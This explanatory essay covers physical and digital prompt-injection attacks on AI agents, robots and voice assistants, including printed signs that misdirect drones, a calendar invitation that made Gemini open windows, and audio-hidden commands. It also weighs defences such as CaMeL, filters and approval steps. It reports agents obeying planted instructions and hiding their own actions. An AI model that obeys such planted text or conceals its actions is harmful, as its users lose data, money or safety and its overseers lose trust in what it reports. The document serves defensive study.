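Cars, drones, robots and smart speakers sense their surroundings with cameras and microphones, so an attacker can attack them by changing a sign, a sound or a beam of light. A software-only agent has no sensors of its own, but it may receive a photograph or recording that someone else made. Some of these agents can also turn on a boiler or open a window.

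### What a physical attack has to survive

Unlike an altered image file, a sticker on a road sign reaches the model only after a printer, the weather and a camera have affected how it looks.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the main obstacles to fooling an image classifier by altering a road sign. The camera's distance and angle change continuously as a car approaches, and the lighting varies. The attacker can alter the sign but not the background. Printers reproduce colors imperfectly, and a change too faint for the camera's sensor has no effect, even if it works in a digital image.

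Researchers who alter files usually limit how far each pixel can move and test whether one known image fools the model. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, considered a whole range of viewing conditions instead. Let x be the original object, x′ the altered one, and t one way a camera might see it, drawn at random from a range T. The attack's success is the share of views in which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer:

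S = P(the model's answer for t(x′) is the chosen one)

The size of the change is the average visible difference across the same views, where d measures how different two images look:

D = average over T of d(t(x′), t(x))

The pixel bound limits every value in a single image, while S and D are both averages. An object can therefore fail from some angles and still count as a strong attack. If the range T covers more conditions, the object generally needs a larger change, which people are more likely to notice.

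Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle designed to make an image classifier label it a rifle, and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labeled it a rifle in 82% of the photographs, something else incorrect in 16%, and a turtle in 2%. A baseball altered to be classified as an espresso was labeled that way 59% of the time. The researchers had full access to the classifier in both cases.

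### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The attack worked in every photograph taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the video frames sampled from a car approaching at up to 20 mph.

These numbers made the experiment famous, but the conditions favored the attackers. They had built the classifier themselves, knew its parameters and cropped each image by hand around the sign. With partly random cropping, the average success rate fell to 70%. A real car also has to find the sign in the whole scene, which requires a different kind of model called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed that the result carried over to detectors, although Eykholt and colleagues report that an improved version of their method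 later fooled detectors.

Two years later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial car's system in real driving conditions. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on whether such results generalize. They tried three published sticker attacks on four recent car models from leading brands, testing 30 combinations of attack, car, sign and the research model used to prepare the stickers, three times each. In 28 combinations, the car detected the sign every time. In the other two, the same car missed a stop sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when attacks prepared on one research model were tried on another.

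One likely reason is that commercial cars remember signs. Three of the four cars retained a sign for at least a minute after the researchers hid it, even if they had shown it for only a second. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. To make the car register a false sign, it has to work only once. Suppose there are m such moments and the attack works at each with independent probability q. The chances of success are then

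hiding a real sign: q^m

showing a false sign: 1 − (1 − q)^m

Over ten moments, an attack that works 90% of the time at each one hides the sign only 35% of the time, because it must work at all ten. Producing a false sign takes only one success, so an attack that works 10% of the time at each moment produces one 65% of the time. Counting successful video frames, as earlier studies did, can therefore be very misleading.

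However, memory can't explain all the attack failures. The car without memory detected the sign in every test too, and the car that missed the stop sign had memory. The tests also took place at 5 mph on a rooftop parking structure. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 meters, so the cars had much longer to detect the sign than they would on a road.

Stickers on road signs can still fool an unprotected classifier. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), four ordinary classifiers correctly identified a real speed limit sign with printed patches in only 6 of 16 tests, while specially trained versions did so in 12. The camera was never more than 4.6 meters away, so the tests are weak evidence of what a moving car would do.

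### Sound and light

Voice assistants were another early target. *DolphinAttack* (2017) showed that some of them accept spoken commands carried by ultrasound, which people can't hear. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the first such attacks worked only from 2 to 175 centimeters away. A later version with 61 speakers reached about 7.6 meters.

Sugawara and colleagues greatly extended the range by using a laser. The microphones in many smart speakers and phones respond to light as if it were sound, so varying a laser's brightness can produce a voice command that nobody in the room hears. The attack worked through closed windows and at up to 110 meters, the longest distance the researchers could safely test.

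Many of the assistants did not check who was speaking and relied on walls and locked doors to keep other people out. The laser bypassed those barriers, and a successful command could unlock a front door or buy something at the owner's expense. But the attacker needed a clear view of the device, careful aim and a similar device to study beforehand, and the attack does not work on an agent without a microphone.

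### Printed commands for robots and vehicles

Stickers on a stop sign can make a classifier mistake it for something else. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, can also read the words on a sign. Some experimental robots and vehicles use these models to decide what to do next, so a stranger can attempt an indirect prompt injection by showing the camera instructions written on paper.

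*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz et al., 2025) tested printed commands on systems running GPT-4o or a small open model, InternVL2.5 8B. The attacker knew the task and the system prompt and could query the model beforehand, but could not see inside it. In a flight simulator, a drone had to choose between two roofs for an emergency landing. It always picked the safe roof when there was no sign, but landed on the hazardous one in 92% of runs when that roof had a misleading sign.

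The researchers also tested a small robotic vehicle in a hallway, with a second vehicle blocking its way. The correct decision was to stop. They photographed the scene with the robot's camera in different positions and lighting, and counted how often the model decided to move forward.

| Condition | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| Sign on the vehicle ahead | 87.8% | 54.3% |
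| Sign beside the route | 92.5% | 42.1% |

InternVL often made the wrong decision without any attack, so the sign accounts for less of its failure rate than the table might suggest. GPT-4o's explanations are more worrying. One mentioned a possible collision and then cited the sign as a reason to think it was safe to proceed.

The wording of the signs mattered more than their appearance. In the landing task, signs with optimized colors but poorly chosen words worked on GPT-4o 6.3% of the time. Signs with well-chosen words in plain colors worked 25.5% of the time, and optimizing both raised the rate to 72.8%. As with the 3D-printed turtle, there was a trade-off between success on one view and success across many. Signs designed for a single image succeeded 84.4% of the time on that image but 48.4% on new ones. Signs designed for several images succeeded about 72% of the time on both those images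 and new ones.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues found much lower rates in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026). They placed printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets, and asked three models to plan the arm's next move from a photograph. The notes worked 27.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless note never had any effect.

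Those averages include notes worded like ordinary labels, which never worked. Notes that appeared to come from an operator or a safety system worked 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the user had phrased the task.

The researchers split each model's rate into two parts, how often its explanation mentioned the note and how often it obeyed a note it had mentioned:

| Model | Mentioned the note | Obeyed, if mentioned | Product |
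|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

GPT-4o resisted mainly by overlooking the notes. That is a fragile kind of safety, since a model with better eyesight could lose it.

The study's 5,670 trials provide less evidence than that many independent trials would, because they used only 63 photographs and repeated each request ten times at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical from one run to the next. The arm never moved. Both studies used models that are now old, so they don't show how current ones would respond. Neither study involved a commercial vehicle or a public road.

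### How digital and physical attacks compare

| | Digital attack | Physical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An account, an address or a page the agent reads | A place near the sensor, or a clear view of it |
| Cost per attempt | Almost nothing | Printing, travel and setting up |
| Repeatability | The same data every time | Changes with light, angle and distance |
| Number of targets | Anyone who can receive the message | Usually whatever passes the object |
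| Traceability | Accounts and logs, which may lead nowhere | Witnesses, cameras and the object itself |
| Time to react | Often seconds, but one fix can protect everyone | Often seconds, and some fixes need new hardware |

Physical attacks take more resources to test than software attacks. Wang and colleagues ran 90 attack tests on their four cars and explain that they lacked the resources for many more, whereas participants in the public prompt injection competition made about 272,000 attempts in three weeks. A physical attacker can narrow this gap by doing most of the work on a computer, so that only putting the object in place takes much effort. Burbano and colleagues searched for effective signs using digital images, and printed a sign only once they had found a good one.

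Access can be a greater obstacle than cost. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack that puts a dotted sticker on the camera. The attacker doesn't have to alter every sign, but does have to touch the victim's equipment. An altered sign beside a road requires no such contact and can affect every vulnerable vehicle that passes, but it can't keep affecting a particular victim who has driven past it.

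Physical attacks usually reach few targets, but broadcasting is an exception. In January 2017, a television presenter quoted a child's request for a dollhouse, and Amazon's Alexa assistant in some viewers' homes tried to order one. Nobody intended an attack, but the incident shows that sound can reach many devices at once.

The row on traceability is the least certain, because none of these studies measured how often attackers would get caught. Physical attackers usually have to be present at some point, which is a deterrent, but they can also remove the evidence. Burbano and colleagues suggest that someone could show a message on a removable display and then delete it. A malicious email normally stays in the mailbox, where investigators can find it, though they may learn nothing about the sender from the account that sent it.

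Defenders may have only seconds to stop an attack in progress, whether a car is passing a false sign or an agent is reading a malicious email. Afterward, to stop the next attack, the company that runs a cloud-based agent can change it for all users at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. The laser attack exploits the microphone itself, so an update can add a check on who is speaking but can't change how an installed microphone responds to light.

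### Whether software-only agents are safer

Taking away an agent's sensors does make it safer, if nothing else changes. Let C be the channels through which an agent receives input and A(C) the attacks that can reach it through them. Without the camera and microphone, the agent has a smaller set of channels, C′, and

A(C′) ⊆ A(C)

Restricting an agent to software interfaces removes its exposure to attacks that use stickers, lasers or ultrasound and adds no new weaknesses. This holds only as long as nobody makes those attacks possible again, for example by letting users upload photographs.

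The argument does not apply to two systems when each has an input channel the other lacks, as with a car's sign reader that takes in camera images and an office assistant that takes in email. Which of these is safer depends on how easily attackers can use each channel and what they could do with it.

An attack's scale can matter more than its success rate. Suppose a printed sign misdirects 90% of the robots that see it. If ten robots pass, nine go the wrong way. The hypothetical email attack described earlier rarely worked on any one victim, but it went to so many mailboxes that about 50 successes would be expected. One vehicle driven into a crowd could do more harm than 50 misleading summaries, but the comparison shows why a company shouldn't worry less about the remaining attacks just because its agent has no camera.

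The published success rates for physical attacks, such as 87.8% and 27.0%, can't be compared directly with the 3.2% from the prompt injection competition. The physical experiments mostly tested older models without safeguards, and the attackers often knew exactly what the system was trying to do, so the difference in rates mostly reflects test design.

### Borderline cases

Some attacks are partly physical and partly digital. It helps to ask separately where the attacker acts and where the harm occurs.

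| Case | Where the attacker acts | What the agent receives | Where the harm lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed sign or scanned page | On paper or another object | An image file | In data or accounts, or with a user who follows bad advice |
| Phone call | At the other end of the line | A transcript or audio data | In data or accounts |
| Agent that controls a home | Online | Text, such as a calendar invitation | In the home |
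| Stolen or altered computer | At the machine | Possibly nothing unusual | In data, accounts or the model |

A physical object can carry an attack to a software-only agent if someone photographs or scans it and the agent receives the file. Suppose an office agent processes scanned invoices, and a dishonest supplier mails one with instructions for the agent printed on it. An employee scans the page and unknowingly delivers the attack. The printed words will survive scanning as long as they remain readable. Invisible changes to pixels probably won't survive, unless the attacker designed them for printing and scanning. If the supplier can email the invoice as a file, the attack is entirely digital and doesn't have to survive either step.

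The sorting robot experiment in effect tested this case, because the models received photographs as files with a written request, just as a software-only agent would. A company whose agent accepts photographs should therefore treat anyone who can put text in front of its users' cameras as a possible attacker.

Assistants in wearable devices make attacks that use physical objects more likely, because the camera picks up whatever is around the user. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) examines such attacks on 12 models, in situations such as finding an exit and judging whether stairs are safe. A person who follows the assistant's directions could get hurt even though the assistant controls no machinery.

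### Phone calls and recordings

An agent that answers the phone may first convert the call into text. Any instructions in the caller's words are then an ordinary prompt injection, which is direct if the caller is the agent's user and indirect if a stranger leaves a voicemail for someone else's assistant.

Newer models can process audio without transcribing it first, which gives attackers more ways to manipulate them. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that hides instructions in a recording through changes that sound to people like natural echo. The attack worked on all 13 models tested, with average success rates of 79% to 96% depending on the goal, even though the attacker did not know what the user would ask. It also made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and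 Microsoft take unauthorized actions, such as emailing user information.

These attacks don't require a loudspeaker in the victim's room, because the altered sound can arrive as data in an uploaded recording, an online video or one participant's audio in a virtual meeting. But the attacker needs the parameters of the target model or a closely related one, which makes the attack much harder than speaking a command aloud.

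Transcribing the audio first removes most of the sound that such an attack manipulates but is not a complete defense. Chen and colleagues note that earlier researchers had developed altered audio that makes speech recognition software produce the wrong words. The false transcript could then contain instructions that no human listener heard.

### The Gemini calendar study

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that an attacker can open an apartment's windows by sending a calendar invitation. The victim used Google's Gemini assistant, which could read the calendar and control devices in the home. The attacker needed only the victim's email address, though in most cases the victim's calendar also had to accept invitations from strangers.

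The invitation's title contained instructions to the assistant. When the user asked about upcoming events, the part of Gemini that handles the calendar returned this title along with the others. Google had designed the system so that only a central model, not the calendar part, could start the part that controls the home. But the central model received the calendar part's output, including the planted instructions, which told it to wait. When the user later thanked the assistant, the central model sent the command to open the windows. In other demonstrations, the same approach turned on a boiler and the lights.

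On the agent's side, this attack was entirely digital. The planted title was an indirect prompt injection, and opening the windows was tool misuse. Only the harm was physical, since an open window could let in a burglar. A list of attacks that need physical access would therefore miss it. Baek and colleagues include cyber-physical risks among the areas of agent security with open research questions.

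Nassi and colleagues rated the practicality of each attack by averaging six scores from 0 (hardest for the attacker) to 3 (easiest). For most of their attacks, the description in the paper gives:

| Factor | Requirement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone | 3 |
| Expertise | About that of a computer science graduate | 2 |
| Opportunity | Any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | The victim's email address | 2 |
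| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 |
| User's part | A common request | 2 |

The average is 2.5, which the paper labels "very likely". That label describes how easy the attack is, not how often attackers try it or succeed. The researchers ran the demonstrations on their own accounts and reported no success rates. The six factors also leave out how many people an attacker can reach, although the paper separately notes that sending more invitations takes negligible effort.

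Nassi and colleagues combined these scores with the possible harm and rated opening the windows a critical risk. They report that 73% of the threats they analyzed were high to critical, although the list in their text gives 10 of 14, or 71%.

The researchers informed Google in February 2025. By late June, Google reported that it had added more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of planted instructions. The paper estimates that suitable safeguards would lower the risk from the windows attack to medium, mainly because an attacker would need far more skill and preparation. The researchers based this estimate on judgment and did not test it with new attacks.

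### Stolen and altered computers

Every software-only agent runs on a physical computer, and someone with access to that computer may not need to fool the model. A thief with an unlocked laptop can type requests as the user. A technician with access to a company's servers might replace the harness, read the agent's memory or copy the model. With a copy of the model, an attacker has the detailed knowledge needed for attacks that use invisible image changes, and can then carry out those attacks remotely against other people's agents.

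Lasers can also interfere with a computer directly. Sugawara and colleagues describe earlier work that used light to flip individual bits in the memory of smartcards and small processors, and later studies that extracted secret keys. These attacks targeted small chips, so they are weak evidence about the servers that run large models.

Most of these threats existed before AI agents, and ordinary measures such as locks and disk encryption address them. An agent adds the risk that its authority to act will continue without its user. If a stolen laptop holds an agent's login credentials for email and other services, changing the user's password may not cancel them, so the owner has to revoke the agent's access separately.

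## Which safeguards remove a threat and which make it rarer

Attacks that need a camera cannot work on an agent without one. Training a model to ignore planted instructions only makes attacks that rely on them succeed less often. Both safeguards are worth using, but an operator who assumes that training removes the threat may give an agent access that would be safe only if attacks never worked.

A planted text's chance of doing harm is r × f × a, the chances that the agent reads it, the model follows it and the harness allows the action. If L is the loss when all three happen, the expected loss from one planted text is

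r × f × a × L

| Safeguard | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Training the model | Lowers f |
| Filters | Lower r by catching planted text, or a by catching the action it leads to |
| Limits on data, tools and network access | Make r or a zero for whatever they exclude |
| Approval steps | Lower a, if the user notices that something is wrong |
| Reversible actions | Lower L |

If any factor is zero, the product is zero whatever the attacker writes. Any smaller reduction can disappear when someone finds a better attack.

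### Training against an automated attacker

In adversarial training, a developer generates attacks on a model and trains the model to resist them. People write good attacks, but too slowly to supply all the examples training needs. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model the company built to write attacks automatically.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a varied group of defending models. Each scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as the body of an email or the output of a tool, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked. The defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so they could not do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and GPT-Red had to find new ones. OpenAI then used the trained GPT-Red to generate training examples for GPT-5.6.

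GPT-Red is a strong attacker. In a copy of the scenarios from the public prompt injection competition, it successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also practiced on a simulation of an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then got the real agent to cut prices and cancel another customer's order.

After the training, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI reports that the model's ordinary abilities did not decline. OpenAI also tested whether the model had begun refusing legitimate requests.

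That result, like GPT-6 Astra's, comes from the attacker that helped train the model. Sol's 3.1% on Gray Swan's 28 scenarios is about 60 times as high, but the comparison is rough because those attacks were indirect. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that take several exchanges and is limited with images, so models trained against it probably get little practice at resisting either kind of attack.

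### Filters and the Opus 4.8 result

A filter looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads, or for dangerous actions in what it is about to do. The simplest filters block known phrases. David C advises against relying on them because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Anthropic uses probes, small detectors that examine a model's internal activity while the model reads.

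The company's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 contains one of the largest published improvements from such safeguards, which cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.5% in a web browser with extended thinking on.

| Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, thinking on | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Scenarios broken, thinking on | 62.8% | 3.9% |
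| Successful attempts, thinking off | 17.8% | 0.0% |
| Scenarios broken, thinking off | 46.5% | 0.0% |

Anthropic ran ten attempts in each of 129 web environments, as it did in its later test of Opus 5. The rates count only attacks that the model viewed. With thinking on, the safeguards reduced successful attempts by a factor of about 60, but broken scenarios by a factor of 16, from 81 to 5. Professional attackers developed the attacks against an earlier model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic warns that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

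Safeguards helped much less in the other two settings. In coding with thinking on, they lowered the attack success rate from 7.03% to 2.09% for one attempt and from 57.5% to 37.5% for 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, the one-attempt rate fell only from 7.14% to 5.11%. The 200-attempt rate rose from 50.0% to 57.1%, but the rise means little because it came from a single attack that got through in a scenario where none had before. In both settings the attacker could refine its attacks over the 200 attempts, so it is unclear from these results whether the safeguards are weaker there or hold up worse against an attacker who adapts.

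How much a filter helps depends on its quality. In an earlier browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A buyer who knew only that the product had a filter would not have known whether the rate was 7.6% or 1.4%.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is a failure by the standards of application security, because attackers will look for the 1% it misses. This is right about an attacker who can keep trying against one target, but less convincing for bulk attacks. In the earlier example of an email sent to 100,000 mailboxes, about 50 attacks would succeed without a filter, and a filter that caught 99% of them at random would reduce that to an average of 0.5.

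Layering filters makes successful attacks rarer. If a model follows 2% of planted instructions and a filter misses 5% of attacks, only 0.1% get past both, as long as the two fail independently. An attacker who can test against both will choose attacks that beat both, so the real rate will be higher. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks got past published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) cites that work when it calls the existing defenses for computer-operating agents fragile.

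### How CaMeL keeps data from choosing actions

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL, a safeguard that does not depend on the model recognizing an attack. CaMeL divides the agent's work between two models and an interpreter, a program that runs other programs one step at a time.

In Willison's example of the design, a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The first model, called the privileged model, receives this request and the tool descriptions, but never the email. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.

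The interpreter then runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the privileged model. To get the address, it gives the email to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and must return text formatted as an email address. Suppose the email contains an instruction, planted by a stranger, to forward the whole mailbox. The instruction may affect the quarantined model's output, but that model can't search or send anything, and the program has no step for forwarding mail.

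The stranger might still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address, and the reminder would go there. An earlier two-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023, had this flaw. CaMeL's interpreter addresses it by attaching tags, called capabilities, to each value to record where it came from and who may read it. An address from an email counts as untrusted, and a policy can restrict sending to trusted recipients. The interpreter can ask the user before sending to anyone else.

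Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the resulting guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that only trusted information determines the plan the agent must follow. Let u be the user's request, d the tool descriptions and z any text an outsider has planted in what the agent reads. The privileged model writes the plan

π = P(u, d)

Since z is not an input to P, no choice of z can add a step to π. In an ordinary agent, z enters the context and can influence every later action. With CaMeL, z can change only the values the plan handles and which of the plan's existing branches runs. Training can't guarantee this, because the model that chooses the actions still reads z.

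### What CaMeL does not guarantee

The guarantee holds only if u and d are trustworthy. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL assumes the user's request, u, is harmless. The companies that hid prompts behind summary buttons put their text in that request. A malicious tool description would also reach the privileged model, as part of d.

Protecting the data values an agent uses is harder than protecting its plan. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that false-data attacks against CaMeL succeeded 25.0% of the time without policies, 23.1% with ordinary policies and 0% with the strictest policies, although complete policies are much harder to write for real systems.

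Policies are harder to write for agents that operate a screen because a click, unlike a call to a function that sends email, has no fixed meaning. It could log in or delete a file depending on where it lands. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the privileged model plan in advance for many possible screens. Their plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 for text-based tasks. An attacker can't add a branch but may be able to steer the agent into a bad one, for example by making an advertisement look like a cookie notice that the agent would close under its plan.

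CaMeL's protection can also fail between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which every agent used CaMeL, and a planted instruction still bypassed the protection. One agent correctly treated the text as untrusted data but included it in a message to a second agent, whose privileged model treated the message as its user's request. To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues send instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

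In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately and 0.0% with the separate channels. These are averages over five models, and almost all of the 12.9% came from two older ones, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). GPT-5.5 had a rate of zero without any of these protections, but they caution against reading that as general resistance, because the benchmark's attacks may have been too weak. The tests used no data policies, so the results concern only the protection of the plan.

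The software may also fall short of the design. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, the interpreter can miss cases where a value depends indirectly on untrusted data. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, tested a simplified imitation of CaMeL that checked commands against a fixed policy but left out the interpreter and the quarantined model. The imitation did not clearly reduce successful attacks, whereas using a model trained to resist injection did. This is weak evidence against the full design, but it suggests that copying only part of it may not protect an agent.

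### How many tasks CaMeL still completes

| Test | Result with CaMeL |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, early figure | Completed 67% of tasks |
| AssetOpsBench, average of five models | Success rate 21.6 percentage points lower |
| AssetOpsBench, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | Success rate 13.4 percentage points lower |
| OSWorld, leading models operating a computer | Kept up to 57% of normal performance |

Tallam and Miller give the first figure, Peters-Gill and colleagues the next two, and Foerster and colleagues the last. In the AssetOpsBench tasks, several agents work together on industrial equipment data. The smaller loss for the two strongest models on these tasks suggests that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning, though two models are weak evidence of a trend. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), which presents a rival system,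 found that CaMeL stopped nearly as many attacks as its own method but completed considerably fewer tasks.

Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined arose because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds an unexpected problem, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the privileged model's plan already provides for that problem. Tasks whose steps come from an outside source are especially difficult. For example, a coding agent following an installation guide has to base its actions on the guide's text, which CaMeL prevents.

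Someone also has to write a policy for each tool and keep it up to date. The CaMeL paper, in a passage Willison quotes, answers "No" to whether CaMeL solves prompt injection and gives this burden as one reason.

### Removing one condition for data theft

A simpler approach is to decide in advance what an agent may combine. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advises users to avoid combining private data, untrusted content and outside communication. Removing any one of the three prevents data theft, even if the model follows every planted instruction.

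The last condition is the hardest to remove completely, because Willison counts any web request as meeting it, including loading an image or even showing the user a link to click. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes two partial measures. Some developers stop agents from automatically opening web addresses that are not publicly indexed, since an attacker could hide stolen data in a specially made address. Others offer a mode in which the agent browses without the user's login credentials.

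Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the three conditions into a design rule and broadens two of them. An agent may have at most two of the following in one session: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. If it needs all three, it should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. The broader conditions also cover some damage besides theft, such as an unwanted payment.

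An email assistant that reads all incoming mail and sends replies has all three. Meta describes three ways to bring such an assistant within the rule:

| Property removed | What the assistant may do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Read only mail from trusted senders | Someone takes over a trusted sender's account |
| Private data | Work in a test environment without real mail | Little of importance, but the assistant is hardly useful |
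| Free communication | Send only to trusted recipients, or after the user has checked the draft | A false summary, or a draft approved without reading |

For the user who wanted to know a delivery date, the last option is probably best. The assistant can read the supplier's message and draft a reply, and the user loses only a few seconds. The first option would work if the supplier were already on the trusted list, but it would exclude new customers. All three options reduce what the assistant can do, so the choice depends on which ability the user can most easily give up.

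The rule applies to one session at a time, but the assistant can save planted text to memory in a session where it can't send anything, then read it in a later session where it can. So an operator would have to treat saved notes as untrusted input too.

Satisfying the rule does not stop every attack. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports a talk in which OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel said research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties. For example, an agent without private data could still post spam. Fogel also warned that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier, because they already included the commands the attacker needed.

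David C describes a stricter rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. After reading a stranger's email, the assistant could do only what the stranger could do, so it couldn't search the rest of the mailbox. This would remove much of the danger, but it would also prevent many of the tasks people want an email assistant to do.

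### Approval steps and reversible actions

If the agent must keep all three properties, the operator can still limit the harm after an attack fools the model. An approval step gives the user a chance to stop an action, and some actions can be undone afterward.

Approval works only if the user pays attention. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 1,000 is malicious. The user will see a malicious request about once every 20 days, after approving hundreds of harmless ones. Willison worries that people in this position will say yes to everything, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that approval steps that users click through can create an illusion of oversight. Even an attentive user needs to see what the action will do. In the Cursor demonstration, the approval window did not show all the data the tool call would send.

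Asking the user less often may therefore work better. Tallam and Miller propose letting the agent read unrestricted material without asking, requiring a quick confirmation when untrusted data affects a change within the user's own files, and requiring stronger checks for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders. They did not test the scheme, but it directs the user's attention to the actions where a mistake would do the most harm.

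Anthropic has replaced many approvals with automated checks. Auto mode, which Willison says is now the default in Claude Code on several plans, scans incoming data for planted instructions and blocks actions that seem dangerous. It doesn't get tired as a person does, but it is a filter and can miss attacks.

Reversible actions help even when nobody notices the attack in time to stop it. An assistant that moves mail to a trash folder does less damage than one that deletes it permanently. The user still has to find out before the folder empties, and participants in the public competition often got agents to hide their own actions. Reversibility doesn't help once a private message has reached a stranger.

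### The dispute over whether prompt injection can be solved

David C and Fogel argue that prompt injection follows from how language models work, because instructions and data share one sequence of tokens. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved.

The near-zero attack success rates of 2026 are the evidence on the other side. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted almost all of GPT-Red's direct attacks, 0.5% of browser attempts succeeded against the protected Opus 4.8, and none succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. The models themselves have also improved. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest gains over Opus 4.8 in its agent safety tests were in resistance to prompt injection.

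The argument from architecture rules out a guarantee from the model itself, but attacks could still have a low success rate, and the argument doesn't apply to the software around the model. CaMeL provides a guarantee about the agent's plan even though an attacker can still fool the models it uses. David C recommends using ordinary software to limit the agent's actions in this way, and Fogel likewise wants developers to restrict what an agent can do after an injection succeeds.

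The test results cover particular products, scenarios and attackers. The Decoder notes that 3.7% of browser attacks succeeded against Opus 5 without auto mode. In Rehberger's small test of Claude Code, targeted attacks usually succeeded even with auto mode on.

The two sides mostly disagree about what "solved" should mean. If it means a guarantee like the one parameterized queries give against SQL injection, no published test of a language model comes close to showing it. If it means that attacks rarely succeed in ordinary use, the best browser products may already have achieved this, at least against attackers no stronger than those in the tests. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. By that advice, a very low rate of successful attacks could be acceptable for an assistant that drafts replies but far too high for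 one that can transfer a company's money to any account without approval.

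## Assessing one particular agent

When NIST asked for advice on securing agents in January, it noted that not every threat applies to every agent and asked how someone could assess a particular one. An operator can do this in six steps:

1. List every channel that feeds the model, including tool descriptions, saved notes and messages from other agents.
2. For each channel, write down everyone who can put data into it.
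3. Strike out the threats that lack something they need.
4. Estimate how often each remaining threat will succeed and how much harm it would do.
5. Record the evidence for each answer.
6. Repeat the assessment when the model, tools or permissions change.

The second step is easy to get wrong because strangers can often write to a channel that belongs to the user, for example by sending a calendar invitation. Chu divides the possible writers into six groups: the developer, the operator, the user, other agents, suppliers, and the environment, which covers everyone whose text the agent comes across. Checking each channel against all six makes it harder to overlook someone.

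To succeed, an attack needs a channel, someone hostile who can write to it, and an ability the agent could use to do the harm. The operator should strike out a threat only if the agent's design rules out one of these. For example, nobody can poison the memory of an agent that has none. A company that has never received a malicious invoice has reason to lower its estimate in step 4, but not to strike out the threat.

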